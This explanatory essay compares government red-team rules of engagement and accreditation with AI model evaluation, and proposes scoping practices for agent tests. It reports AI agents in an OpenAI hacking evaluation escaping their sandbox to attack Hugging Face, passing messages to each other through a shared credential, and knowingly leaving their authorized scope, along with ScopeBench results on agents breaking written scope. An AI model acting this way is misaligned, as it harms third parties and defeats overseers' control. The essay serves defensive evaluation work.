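# Rules of engagement and deconfliction: from government red teams to AI model evaluation

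## What red teams and model evaluations are

A red team is a group with permission to act as an adversary against an organization's systems, in order to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. The name comes from war games, in which Prussian officers of the early nineteenth century used red pieces for the enemy. American analysts kept the color for the Soviet Union in Cold War simulations, and the National Security Agency (NSA) brought the method to computer security in the 1980s (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The aim is to help the defenders. According to the *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the team demonstrates what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use the term for many tests of their models.

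A penetration test is narrower than a red team exercise. SAMA's *Penetration Testing Versus Red Teaming* (2019), a page of the Saudi central bank's rulebook, distinguishes the two by purpose: a penetration test covers a limited target thoroughly, often a single application, while a red team exercise tests the resilience of the whole organization, including whether anybody notices the attack and what they do next.

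Two exercises by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revealed a difference in how defenders responded that a penetration test of one application would probably have missed. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), security staff at a water organization cut off three affected workstations after about ten, two and twenty minutes. At a government organization, the tools also raised alerts, but the defenders did not respond effectively, partly because of noise among the alerts and poor links between security staff and system owners. CISA continued from a foothold that the water organization's own staff provided, and eventually reached sensitive systems at both organizations.

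In an invented example, a state health agency hires a red team to find out whether an intruder could reach its patient records. Before the work starts, the agency and the team write rules of engagement (ROE). The team may attack the office network and the records system, and may send staff deceptive emails. It may not touch hospital equipment on the same network, and once it has proved that it can open the records, it must stop and copy nothing. The agency's chief information officer signs as the authorizing official, the person with the formal power to accept the risk of a test on that system. The signature matters as much as the prohibitions because, under the definition in NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, the rules give the team authority to carry out the listed activities without asking again each time.

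On the defending side, only the deputy head of security and a network manager know about the test. As its trusted agents, they keep it secret from the analysts who watch for intrusions. In the second week, an analyst reports a strange login. The deputy calls the red team, which finds the login in its own log, and the deputy lets the analyst keep investigating as if it came from a real attacker. Two days later the analyst reports another login, and this time the red team has no record of it. Checking whether activity belongs to the test or to a real attacker is called deconfliction. (The word also covers keeping a test out of the way of other operations.) The second login turns out to come from a real intruder, which makes it a collateral finding, an important discovery outside the test's purpose. The ROE list a real intruder as a stop condition, an event that pauses or ends the test, so the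 red team pauses and the agency's incident responders take over.

Real engagements produce surprises of this sort. During the assessment described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024), the red team found an opening left by an earlier program for reporting security flaws. The team used it for its own test and immediately told the organization's trusted agents.

### Three roles, and who knows about the test in each

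How much secrecy a test needs depends on its purpose. Instruction 8585.01, in effect since January 2024, gives the US Department of Defense's cyber red teams three roles and reserves all three for teams certified by the NSA and accredited by US Cyber Command (DoD, 2024).

An *acquisition tester* attacks a system that DoD is still developing or buying, in coordination with a test organization or the office that manages the program. The tester can work openly with the system's owners, so everyone involved may know about the test.

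An *operational vulnerability assessor* works on live networks and tests the organizations that defend them as well as the technology. During these tests, only trusted agents know which specific actions the team is taking. Other staff might know that a test is under way, but not what the team is doing or when. Trusted agents sign a non-disclosure agreement before they receive any information. Without authorization, they may not reveal when operations begin or end, or which machines and accounts are involved.

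In the third role, *aggressor*, the team plays the enemy, or "opposing force", in a military exercise. It imitates a particular adversary at a pace that suits the trainees, and it may disrupt their operations when authorized by the exercise control cell, which runs the exercise. The control cell therefore knows what the team is doing. DoD does not specify how much the trainees know, though they would normally know they are in an exercise.

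A single engagement can also start in secret and later become open. In its SILENTSHIELD assessments, CISA first imitates a foreign state's hackers for a long period without telling the defenders, then works directly with the defenders on the strengths and weaknesses it found.

### Four kinds of model evaluation

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The evaluator is whoever runs the test, inside or outside the company that made the model. People often call adversarial evaluations AI red teaming, a label that covers a wide range of work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods. Their targets ranged from plain chat interfaces to deployed agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal on their own. The time allowed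 ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

Four kinds of evaluation need separate treatment because their risks differ. In the table, the provider is the company that makes and serves the model, and the deployer is the organization that builds it into a working system. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it.

| Evaluation | Attacker | Defender | What could come to harm |
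|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model through its public interface | The evaluator, playing a malicious or careless user | The model's training to refuse, plus the provider's filters and monitoring | People on the receiving end of bad output; the evaluator who has to read it |
| Pre-release testing with special access | The evaluator, with the provider's help | The provider's safeguards, perhaps unfinished | The provider's secrets; the public, if dangerous material leaks or the test misses a danger |
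| Capability test of an agent in a sandbox | The agent, on the evaluator's orders | A mock target inside; the sandbox and the staff who watch it | Anyone whose systems the agent can reach if the sandbox fails |
| Test of an agent deployed among real systems | The evaluator, and the agent itself if it goes astray | The deployer's security staff, plus the provider's safeguards | The deployer's data, money and operations; customers and other companies |

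Prompting a model through a public interface requires little more than an account. Pre-release testing most closely matches NIST's definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. It resembles the acquisition tester's job. The evaluator may get a version of the model without its usual filters, or information about how it works that no customer has.

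In a sandbox test, the system being tested is the attacker rather than the target. To measure how well an agent can hack, an evaluator builds a practice network and tells the agent to break in. Nobody depends on that network, so the defense that matters is the containment that keeps the agent inside the sandbox. Containment can fail. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

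Testing a model connected to real systems is more like the assessor's work on a live network. An agent that handles a company's mail can open files and send messages in the company's name. If an evaluator tricks it into sending one, the message goes to a real recipient who never agreed to a test.

Unlike an ordinary target such as a mail server, an agent being tested can act on its own and seek out other systems. ROE work on a red team because its members have read them, agreed to them and would face consequences for breaking them. An agent has made no such agreement, so its limits have to come from its training, its instructions and the technical barriers around it. An outside evaluator usually controls only the instructions and the barriers.

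The attacker may be a model even when the target is a simple chatbot. Of the 228 items that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 190 were automated methods. They found that instructions for human testers frequently include rules about what not to do, whereas instructions for attacking agents often state that the agent has no ethical constraints. This is presumably meant to keep the attacking model from refusing. It probably does little damage when the target is a chat window, but it would be a strange starting point for an attacker with real tools.

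### The dispute over the analogy

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialized form of cyber red teaming and should adopt its practices, including formal ROE. Their best argument is that a chatbot or an agent is a model inside layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest, so a team that tests only the model or only the software is not imitating a real attacker. Yet the research literature is divided along this line. In a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams, no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper reported a pre-engagement stage, which is when a cyber team would settle its ROE.

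Sinha and colleagues say the rules protect both parties. The host organization gets limits on the testing and an agreed timetable for disclosure. The testers get legal protection for work in good faith, which the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not offer. They also give an example of poorly coordinated disclosure. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from models. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too.

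They concede that the comparison fits agents less well. If the worry is that a system acts against its developers' intentions, the software itself is the adversary, and the closest equivalent in security practice is the insider threat, such as an employee who turns against the employer. In 2025 they thought such systems posed very little risk so far. That view is hard to maintain after the Hugging Face break-in, which if anything makes the insider comparison more useful.

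Critics of the analogy point to harms that need no attacker. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. They argue that red teaming's origins in security lead people to picture harm as something a hostile actor inflicts, and so to overlook the context, the kind of interaction and the particular user. One of the studies they cite found that language models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English than to speakers of Standard American English. No single answer has to look like a failure for this harm to occur. A count of successful attacks on the model will miss it, because the harm depends on who the user is and what somebody does with the answer.

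*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It asks who gets to define bad behavior and points out that public events let people test only systems that companies have already built. Some security experts object that prompt attacks are closer to stress testing of software than to cyber red teaming, according to *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

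Sinha and colleagues partly answer this objection. They accept that social harms lie beyond the usual scope of security work, and they would have teams consult psychologists, sociologists or virologists where an engagement covers such risks. This would supply the missing expertise, but a method that starts from what an adversary would do offers little help when the harm arises in everyday use, without an attacker.

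Still, the two camps disagree mostly about what a test should look for, and they are closer on rules of engagement than they first appear. Majumdar and colleagues criticize current AI red teaming for focusing narrowly on the model and warn that cyber practice may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically, but they still recommend rules of engagement for evaluators. Singh and colleagues want AI testers to borrow more from military and security red teams, whose work often exposes failings in an organization as well as in its machines.

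Some experimental evidence supports the critics' view that written instructions affect what a test finds. Feffer and colleagues turned five real sets of red-teaming instructions into 45 variants, gave each to the same attacking model, and ran 22,500 attacks against five target models. Instructions that named a risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that explicitly defined harm did worse. Human testers might respond differently, but the result is a reason to separate limits on what testers may touch from guidance on what they should look for. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an undated essay from The AI Research Center, similarly proposes settling the target, the authority and the safety boundary in advance and leaving testers free to explore within them.

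The case for borrowing government ROE is strongest where a test can reach something that belongs to someone else. An evaluator who gives an agent access to a company's mailboxes needs an authorizing official for the same reason a red team does. A researcher who checks a chatbot for dialect bias hardly needs one, but does need a good sample and people who know the dialect.

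## Who is allowed to test

DoD lets a cyber red team onto its live networks only after two bodies have approved it. The NSA first certifies that the team can imitate an adversary well and without causing damage. US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, then accredits the team to work across the boundaries between DoD's networks. DoD had only ten such teams in September 2019, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020).

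### How a DoD team earns approval

Under DoD's 2024 instruction, the head of a team's own service or agency must nominate the team. The NSA examines the team and sends a recommendation to Cyber Command, and DoD's chief information officer settles any dispute over the result.

*Coast Guard cyber team moves up to the big leagues* (Murray, 2024) describes how one red team went through the NSA certification process. The Coast Guard formed the team in 2021, and it almost immediately began collecting the documents and training the NSA requires. In May 2023 the NSA gave it interim authority to operate while a certified Army team observed as its mentor. Applicants must complete three mentored operations. The Coast Guard team completed four in nine months, on top of its regular work.

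NSA examiners visited the team for three and a half days in February 2024. They reviewed its administration and tested whether it could get into a network, stay there and move to other systems without being caught, questioning members as they worked. The ten-person team passed a month later. The larger Army and Navy teams had each needed more than five years.

*Tackling DoD Cyber Red Team Deficiencies Through Systems Engineering* (Schab, 2017) lists the areas on which examiners score a team: administration, planning and reporting, training, procedures, operations support and tools. The details are classified. The certificate belongs to the team as a whole, and when Schab wrote, teams had to earn it again every three years. The military members, who do most of the hands-on hacking, move to new posts every few years, so a team near the end of its cycle might have few of the people who passed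 the exam. DoD now requires teams to report significant personnel changes to Cyber Command.

Schab complained mainly that the process checked whether a team could work on live networks without harming them, but not whether it could convincingly portray a particular adversary. Some teams were noticeably better at this than others, yet all of them held the same certificate. The Inspector General had similarly found in 2012 that the process did not assess skills effectively. The 2024 instruction does require the NSA to evaluate how well teams emulate adversaries, and the Coast Guard's practical tests suggest that examiners now look at it, but outsiders can't tell how much it counts because the scoring is secret.

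### Vetting the tools

A badly written attack tool might accidentally crash a server or leave an opening that a real intruder finds later. Software on a DoD network ordinarily needs its own formal approval, and a red team that had to get approval for every tool on every network would spend much of its time on paperwork.

DoD approves the way teams build their tools, so an accredited team does not need separate approval for its tool kit on each network. Cyber Command develops a standard process with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's operational testing office and the services that own red teams, and a department-wide risk committee oversees it. The team must keep a "body of evidence" about its tools and show it to Cyber Command or the testing office on request. The instruction lists the aims of the process as safety, security, reliability and efficiency, but does not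 specify what the evidence must contain.

An accredited team still needs an authorizing official to approve each test. It also needs explicit authorization from Cyber Command to work on another DoD component's networks.

DoD also requires accredited testers when it buys cloud services from private companies. *Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (DoD, 2025) requires DoD components to include independent, realistic testing by a certified and accredited DoD team in every contract for cloud services, so a company that wants the business has to accept testers it did not choose.

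### Civilian schemes in Britain and the EU

In finance, the organization being tested usually hires the testers, so someone else has to vouch for them. The UK's scheme, CBEST, has existed since 2014. Under the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a bank hires two independent companies. One works out who might attack the bank and how, and the other carries out the attack. Both need CBEST accreditation, which an industry body called CREST administers. CREST also certifies the managers who run the work day to day.

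Few firms are accredited for CBEST. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks*, an undated report of one company's announcement, puts the number at 16. CREST does not treat accreditation as enough to make a test safe. In *CREST publishes guidance on Threat-Led Penetration Testing for Financial Services*, Healy (2026) presents it as one measure among several, alongside the bank's own control of the test and its power to order a temporary halt.

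The Cyber Scheme, another British body, offers a *Red Team Manager Assessment* that is closer to an interview and is explicitly non-technical. Assessors ask candidates what they would do in specific situations, such as when a client is under pressure or the client's own control group turns hostile. Candidates also have to show that they know the law and can look after their staff. Companies that sell red teaming, including KPMG, PwC and NCC Group, helped design the assessment, and they have an interest in who gets to do the work as well as knowledge of it.

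The EU has no single equivalent of CREST. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms chosen by their supervisors to undergo this kind of test. Article 27 sets conditions for the testers. They need a strong reputation, proven expertise and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, and they must provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of testing. They must also either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.

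The technical standards under DORA also require an outside testing team to have a manager with at least five years in the field and two more testers with at least two years each. The European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU, its older framework for these tests, in 2025 to match. DORA allows in-house testers if the supervisor approves, but a firm that uses them must bring in outsiders for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only outsiders.

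### Who tests AI models, and on what terms

No organization certifies AI evaluators the way the NSA and CREST certify security testers. The fullest recent account is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. It found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to the most advanced models. Companies decide case by case, and their security requirements vary.

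The two main government bodies test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including searching for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. In Hurel and colleagues' account, neither body certifies other testers.

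Private evaluators include METR, which measures how well AI handles substantial tasks, Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals, and Irregular, which specializes in cybersecurity. Their access depends largely on agreements with each provider. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code does not define "sufficient". OpenAI has its own vetting program for cybersecurity only, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved security researchers more permissive models.

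RUSI's proposal starts from three levels of access, which Hurel and colleagues took from earlier research.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers, with basic documentation | Basic outside checks; finding some weaknesses |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, more documentation and the ability to retrain the model on chosen examples | Drawing out abilities that ordinary prompting misses |
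| White-box | The model's full internals, its training data and the developer's own test findings | The most accurate assessment of risk |

Hurel and colleagues rate the security risks of each kind of access, from theft of the model to accidental leaks. Even black-box access carries some risk, since an evaluator's queries could help someone copy a model's abilities. They rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous. Every kind of access becomes riskier if credentials are stolen or accounts stay open after the test. The ratings are based on the judgement of experts, 39 in all, who took part in three workshops and consultations. Hurel and colleagues want to refine them with data from real evaluations.

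Many of the safeguards Hurel and colleagues propose would look familiar to a DoD red team. An evaluator's staff would go through security screening, and the evaluator would have to pass a check of its own security before getting access. Credentials would expire automatically. An evaluator who discovered a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours, and people doing research in good faith would get legal protection. Hurel and colleagues assign each safeguard either to the developer or to the developer and evaluator jointly. No independent body would decide who is fit to test, so developers would still choose their evaluators, though on more consistent terms.

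### The case for and against accrediting evaluators

The best argument for accreditation is that it could get evaluators better access. Providers withhold information because they fear leaks, and this keeps evaluators from testing models properly. A certificate recognized by several providers would let an evaluator prove once, rather than to each company, that it handles sensitive material safely. The public has an interest too, because an evaluator with an unreleased, unfiltered model is a target for theft.

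Providers could still capture an accreditation scheme. An evaluator that depends on a provider for access, and perhaps for money, has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and certification would not change that if providers controlled the certificate. Google supported the RUSI project, and AI companies took part in its workshops, along with evaluators and independent researchers. Their involvement is a reason to want an accreditor that providers neither fund nor control, though it does not discredit the proposals, most of which are ordinary security practice. DoD's cloud contracts suggest another remedy, in which a large customer makes independent testing a condition of sale.

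Accreditation could also shut out people who do useful work. Even with government backing, the Coast Guard team needed almost three years to get accredited, and its members sometimes studied for four to six hours after a day's work. A university group or a small charity could hardly do the same. Hurel and colleagues cite a warning by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". Accreditation should allow deeper access without restricting the access people already have. Someone who checks a chatbot for dialect bias, for example, should not need a certificate to keep an ordinary account.

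The hardest problem is that nobody has agreed on what makes an evaluator skilled. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires different knowledge from testing whether it deceives its users. Methods are also unsettled. Feffer and colleagues got different attack success rates from the same attacking model by changing only its written instructions. DoD had a narrower job to define, yet its Inspector General reported that it was still measuring skill poorly in 2012. A skill standard written now for AI evaluators would probably lock in today's methods.

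Safe handling is much easier to check than skill. An accreditor can find out whether an evaluator screens its staff, protects its credentials and deletes data when it should. It makes sense to certify safe handling first and judge skill by published work for now. Such a certificate would have the weakness Schab saw in DoD's, because readers could mistake proof of safe conduct for proof of competence. It should therefore state which of the two it covers.

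Another gap in the RUSI proposal is that it covers only outside evaluators. The NSA examines DoD's red teams even though most are in-house, and DORA also sets conditions for banks' own testers. A scheme limited to outside evaluators would not have covered the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Certifying an automated attacker

Accreditors may soon have to consider AI agents as attackers. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) asks in *Test and Evaluation Resources* for more red teams and for cyber testers with more expertise in attack and defense that use AI. DoD defines a red team as a group of personnel, so an AI agent would presumably count as one of the team's tools and need a body of evidence. That category is an awkward fit because an agent chooses many of its own steps, so the agent would also need the kind of practical exam the NSA gives a team.

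The certificate would have to list the exact model version, the instructions, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the agent's permissions, because a change to any of these can change what the agent does. Swapping in a new model is like replacing every member of a human team, and providers release new models far more often than every three years. If the agent runs on a provider's servers, the provider would also have to promise not to alter the model during the engagement.

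Three mentored operations would be far too few for an agent. Examiners can predict a person's later conduct from a few operations because people are fairly consistent, but they would have to measure how often an agent strays over many trials. If it completes *n* independent trials without leaving its permitted targets, they can be about 95% confident that it strays in fewer than 3/*n* of such trials. Showing that it strays less than once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a new version would need its own. The trials should include tempting systems that are clearly off limits and an order to stop halfway through. Even then, a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real operations.

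A more practical course is to certify mainly the technical barriers around the agent, the logs, and a human team able to stop the agent at any moment, since these stay the same from one model to the next. Each new model would still need testing, but a failure in the model would be less likely to make the whole engagement fail.

Accreditation applies to AI evaluation with some changes. It suits evaluators who handle unreleased models or a model's internals, and anyone, including a provider's own staff, who runs agents that could reach other people's systems. People who test through an ordinary account should not need it. For now, accreditation should certify safe handling rather than skill. A lasting certificate like the one DoD gives a human team would not work for an automated attacker, because the next version may behave differently.

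## Writing down what may be tested and how

An accredited team still needs written ROE for each test. The template in NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Special Publication 800-115, 2008) is a good starting point. It has no field for a language model, but most of its fields cover people, places and permission, and a model evaluation needs those too.

### The NIST template, field by field

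The template opens with the purpose and scope of the test. For the health agency in the invented example, the purpose would be to find out whether an intruder could reach patient records. Without a stated purpose, the team might spend two weeks on the agency's public website and report forty flaws without finding out whether the records are exposed. The introduction also has a place for assumptions and risks. If the agency assumes it has a working backup of the records system, someone should record that assumption so that it gets checked before the test rather than after an accident.

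The target field lists systems by network address or another identifier, along with an "exclude list" of systems the team may not test. NIST calls the exclusions crucial. The agency's hospital equipment shares a network with its office computers, so a team given only a range of addresses could easily scan a patient monitor and crash it. Tests also often turn up systems that are on neither list because nobody knew about them. The safest default is that anything on neither list is off limits until a named person adds it.

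NIST also wants the parties to agree on the permitted techniques, including whether testers may install, change or run files on the target machines, and on what happens to those files afterwards. Otherwise, testers might leave tools behind that nobody removes. Tests that involve entering a building need a signed form with contact details, which testers can show to guards or police who take them for intruders.

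The schedule covers hours as well as dates. NIST suggests evenings for technical tests of a busy site, but notes that real attackers don't keep to a timetable. A team with no agreed hours might slow down a clinic's records system while patients are being seen. The template also covers the places the team may test from, the tools it may use and a way to tell its machines from the organization's own. Without these details, defenders have little to compare an alert with.

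The template has a table for the names of the test team, management and incident responders, and it includes the criteria for halting and resuming the test. If testers gain administrator rights on a critical system, NIST wants them to notify the person named in the ROE immediately. Without a name and phone number, a serious vulnerability would stay open while the testers looked for someone to tell.

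The data-handling field sets out how testers collect, store, send and destroy what they find. Test results show how to break into the organization, and a team with no deletion date may still have them on a laptop years later. Some organizations bar outside testers from keeping any data after the final report, in which case NIST wants someone inside the organization to verify the deletion. The testers' log should record at least the time, the tester, the machines involved, the tool and the command. The log also helps testers answer an accusation that they caused an outage. A separate field sets out what each report must contain and how often reports are due, so that testers don't hold urgent findings for the final report.

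At least the leader of the test team and a senior manager sign the last page of the document to confirm that they understand the scope and boundaries. Finding everyone who must sign is harder when several organizations own the systems, but without the signatures the team has no proof of permission.

### What a model evaluation has to add

*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* starts from the NIST template and adds the details an AI test needs. The most important detail is which decision the result will inform and who will make it. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot needs different evidence from a researcher looking for unfamiliar failures. Evaluators should also write the scoring rule before they see any results. Otherwise they can decide afterwards what counts as a failure, and nobody is responsible for acting on it.

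The ROE, like a certificate for an automated attacker, must identify the exact model version and its system instructions, which are the text a provider or deployer puts before each conversation. They should also record the date of access and the settings that control how much the model's answers vary. If a provider won't disclose one of these, the essay recommends recording that as a limitation of the test.

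The record must also list which safeguards are on. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes several stages at which outsiders can test a model, from an early version with no safeguards to the finished product. Testing an early version can reveal what the model is able to do, but gives little evidence of how safe the product will be. Testing the finished product covers everything a customer would encounter, but the results come after customers have started using it. If the ROE don't specify the stage, evaluators may spend weeks on failures that the next version would have fixed.

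*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 of 898 tasks, with its own safeguards and the targets' standard defenses turned off and a two-hour limit on each task. It averaged about 375 model calls and $35 per task. Without these details, a reader could not tell whether the result applied to a product on sale or to a well-defended target.

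For an agent, the ROE should also list every tool, any memory that lasts between attempts, and every credential. Tools and credentials determine what the agent can reach. If memory carries over, one attempt can affect the next, and the evaluator can no longer treat them as separate trials. Each credential needs an owner, a purpose and an expiry date, and agents that are supposed to work separately should not share one. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) describes how such agents used a shared credential for a software-package server to leave each other messages.

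The number of attempts affects what a clean result means. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works once in 200 attempts on average has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 500.

A computing budget limits how long the agent can work on each attempt. More computing usually means better results, so evaluators need to know the budget to compare tests. It is also a safety limit. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the improvised message board.

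### Whether agents keep to a written scope

An agent faces no penalty for breaking the rules of engagement, so evaluators have to test whether it will stay within scope when that would keep it from reaching its goal.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 hacking tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking the stated scope. In one, the agent has an ordinary account on a company's helpdesk and must check whether that account can read a code in a restricted ticket. It may try to open the ticket, but it may not change who owns it. Opening the ticket fails, and the agent can then discover an internal function that would reassign the ticket to its own account. An agent that respects the scope gives up on the code instead of using that function.

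Eight models stayed in scope in 34.4% to 86.7% of their runs, and hacking skill was a poor predictor of how often they did. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of the unrestricted tasks and stayed in scope in 70.0% of restricted runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.1% of the unrestricted tasks but stayed in scope in only 34.4% of restricted runs. Trinity Large Thinking stayed in scope most often, but it completed only 12.2% of the unrestricted tasks, so it may have stayed in scope in some runs only because it lacked the skill to go outside it.

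Each scope came in two versions, a short casual note and a formal brief with a section headed "Rules of Engagement". Across all the models, the formal version worked no better. Pasting a well-drafted ROE document into an agent's instructions may therefore give no more control over the agent than a casual note.

Violations were also easy to miss. A simple check for whether the agent had submitted the forbidden code caught 227, and a second model that read the full record of each remaining run flagged 331 more. An expert who reviewed a sample of the model's decisions agreed with 36 of 50 flags, so the true number of additional violations is probably lower than 331, but the simple check still missed about half of all violations.

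ScopeBench probably overstates how often agents would go out of scope in ordinary work, because a real test usually offers some permitted way to make progress. The tasks also resemble hacking competitions, and a model that thought it was playing a game might behave differently with a real client. The benchmark is still a useful test of how agents behave when they get stuck.

Putting a person in charge of the agent doesn't reliably keep testing in scope. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, gave 40 testers the same written scope and eight hours each on identical practice networks. Half of them could use an AI agent, and 15 of those 20 went out of scope at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked without AI. The assisted group made 505 out-of-scope attempts, the unassisted group made 8, and the same agent working alone made 73. Four people accounted for 87% of the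 assisted group's attempts.

The assisted testers also averaged more valid findings, 15.3 compared with 5.6. They may have strayed out of scope more often partly because they did more testing. Whatever the reason, a client's excluded server could still go down as a result. It seems that when a tester hands most of the work to an agent, the person who agreed to the scope no longer chooses each target.

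Yu and colleagues' survey of practitioners supports the same conclusion. Of 60 people who mostly gave an agent a whole goal to pursue, 26 named departures from scope or safety limits as a main problem, compared with 1 of 18 who used AI for help with small tasks. One respondent explained that an agent can lose track of its limits when it compresses the record of a long session.

### Impossible tasks and better instructions

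Caldwell and colleagues created dead ends on purpose, whereas OpenAI included them by accident when it ran ExploitGym in July 2026, in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal attempts. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

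Some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard. Others may be impossible, which ExploitGym's developers did not intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses "impossible" to mean that nobody could build the required attack from the flaw the task supplies. METR also found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so a clearer description of the scope would probably not have been enough to stop them.

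Firmer instructions and better tooling might have made a large difference. OpenAI ran the evaluation with short, generic system instructions. It later built a test to measure how often a model attacks out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to under 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the production instructions and tooling of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

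OpenAI changed the instructions and the tooling together, so this result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. The result is compatible with the ScopeBench finding. ScopeBench compared two wordings of the same limit, and telling an agent about a limit can matter a great deal even if formal language adds nothing. But a rate under 1% of baseline is not zero, and METR reports that the ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents.

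I would draw two practical rules from this for the ROE.

The rules of engagement for an agent should state what the agent should do when it cannot finish a task, and should count an honest report of failure as an acceptable result. Evaluators should also look for broken tasks before the test and limit the time an agent can spend on any task that no model has solved.

Training can also lead an agent to go outside the scope. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around the limits of their environment, and that such probing increased during one training run. An evaluator measuring a model's maximum ability may also have good reason to leave out the production safeguards, and must then rely mainly on technical barriers to keep the agent within scope.

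### Turning the scope into technical limits

*ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI penetration testers, gives the agent standing instructions that are a good example of a careful written scope. They limit the agent to one web address and the pages under it, and forbid destructive actions. They also tell it to treat anything the target sends back as evidence, never as instructions. NIST's template has no such rule, presumably because text on a web page is unlikely to persuade a human tester to attack a different target. The instructions also tell the agent not to ask for clarification. This suits an automated benchmark, but on a live network an agent that is unsure whether a server is in scope should stop and ask, as a human tester would.

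Evaluators can also put the check outside the agent. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes having a separate model estimate the probability that each newly discovered system is within the authorized scope, and having a person decide the doubtful cases. If the scope covers all of a company's subdomains except "staging", and the agent finds one called "internal-staging", the check might return 0.55 and refer the question to a person. The same input always gets the same answer, but that answer can be wrong. Where the permitted addresses are known in advance, a firewall that blocks everything else is simpler and safer.

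OpenAI has since tightened limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation. It is restricting outbound connections to approved destinations, running high-risk work inside virtual machines and adding two separate layers of network isolation. It is also restricting or replacing shared services, because the agents had reached the internet through the package server. Under NIST's template, that server was test equipment. An ROE document for agents should put such equipment on the exclude list, and the evaluator should assume the agent may attack it anyway.

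Hacking evaluations need particular care because the agent's task is to break through a barrier. In ExploitGym, the secret code that proves success lies outside the agent's authorized scope, and the agent must get past the target's protections to reach it. An instruction to "stay within your permissions" would contradict the task. The scope has to name the barrier the agent may break, and the evaluator has to make sure the others hold.

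### A one-page scope for a customer-service agent

Suppose an online furniture shop wants an agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. Two testers want to know whether a dishonest customer could persuade it to pay money the shop doesn't owe or reveal another customer's details. They use an attacking model to play the customers. The details below are invented.

| Field | What the parties agree | What enforces it |
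|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without human approval from April 1, 2027; the head of customer service decides | Management |
| Pass mark | No improper refunds or disclosures; any failure means a fix and a full rerun | Payment log; a search of replies for customers' details |
| System | One exact model version, system instructions version 14, production settings | Software logs the version with every reply and pauses if it changes |
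| Safeguards | The provider's filters and the shop's fraud check, both on | Locked configuration |
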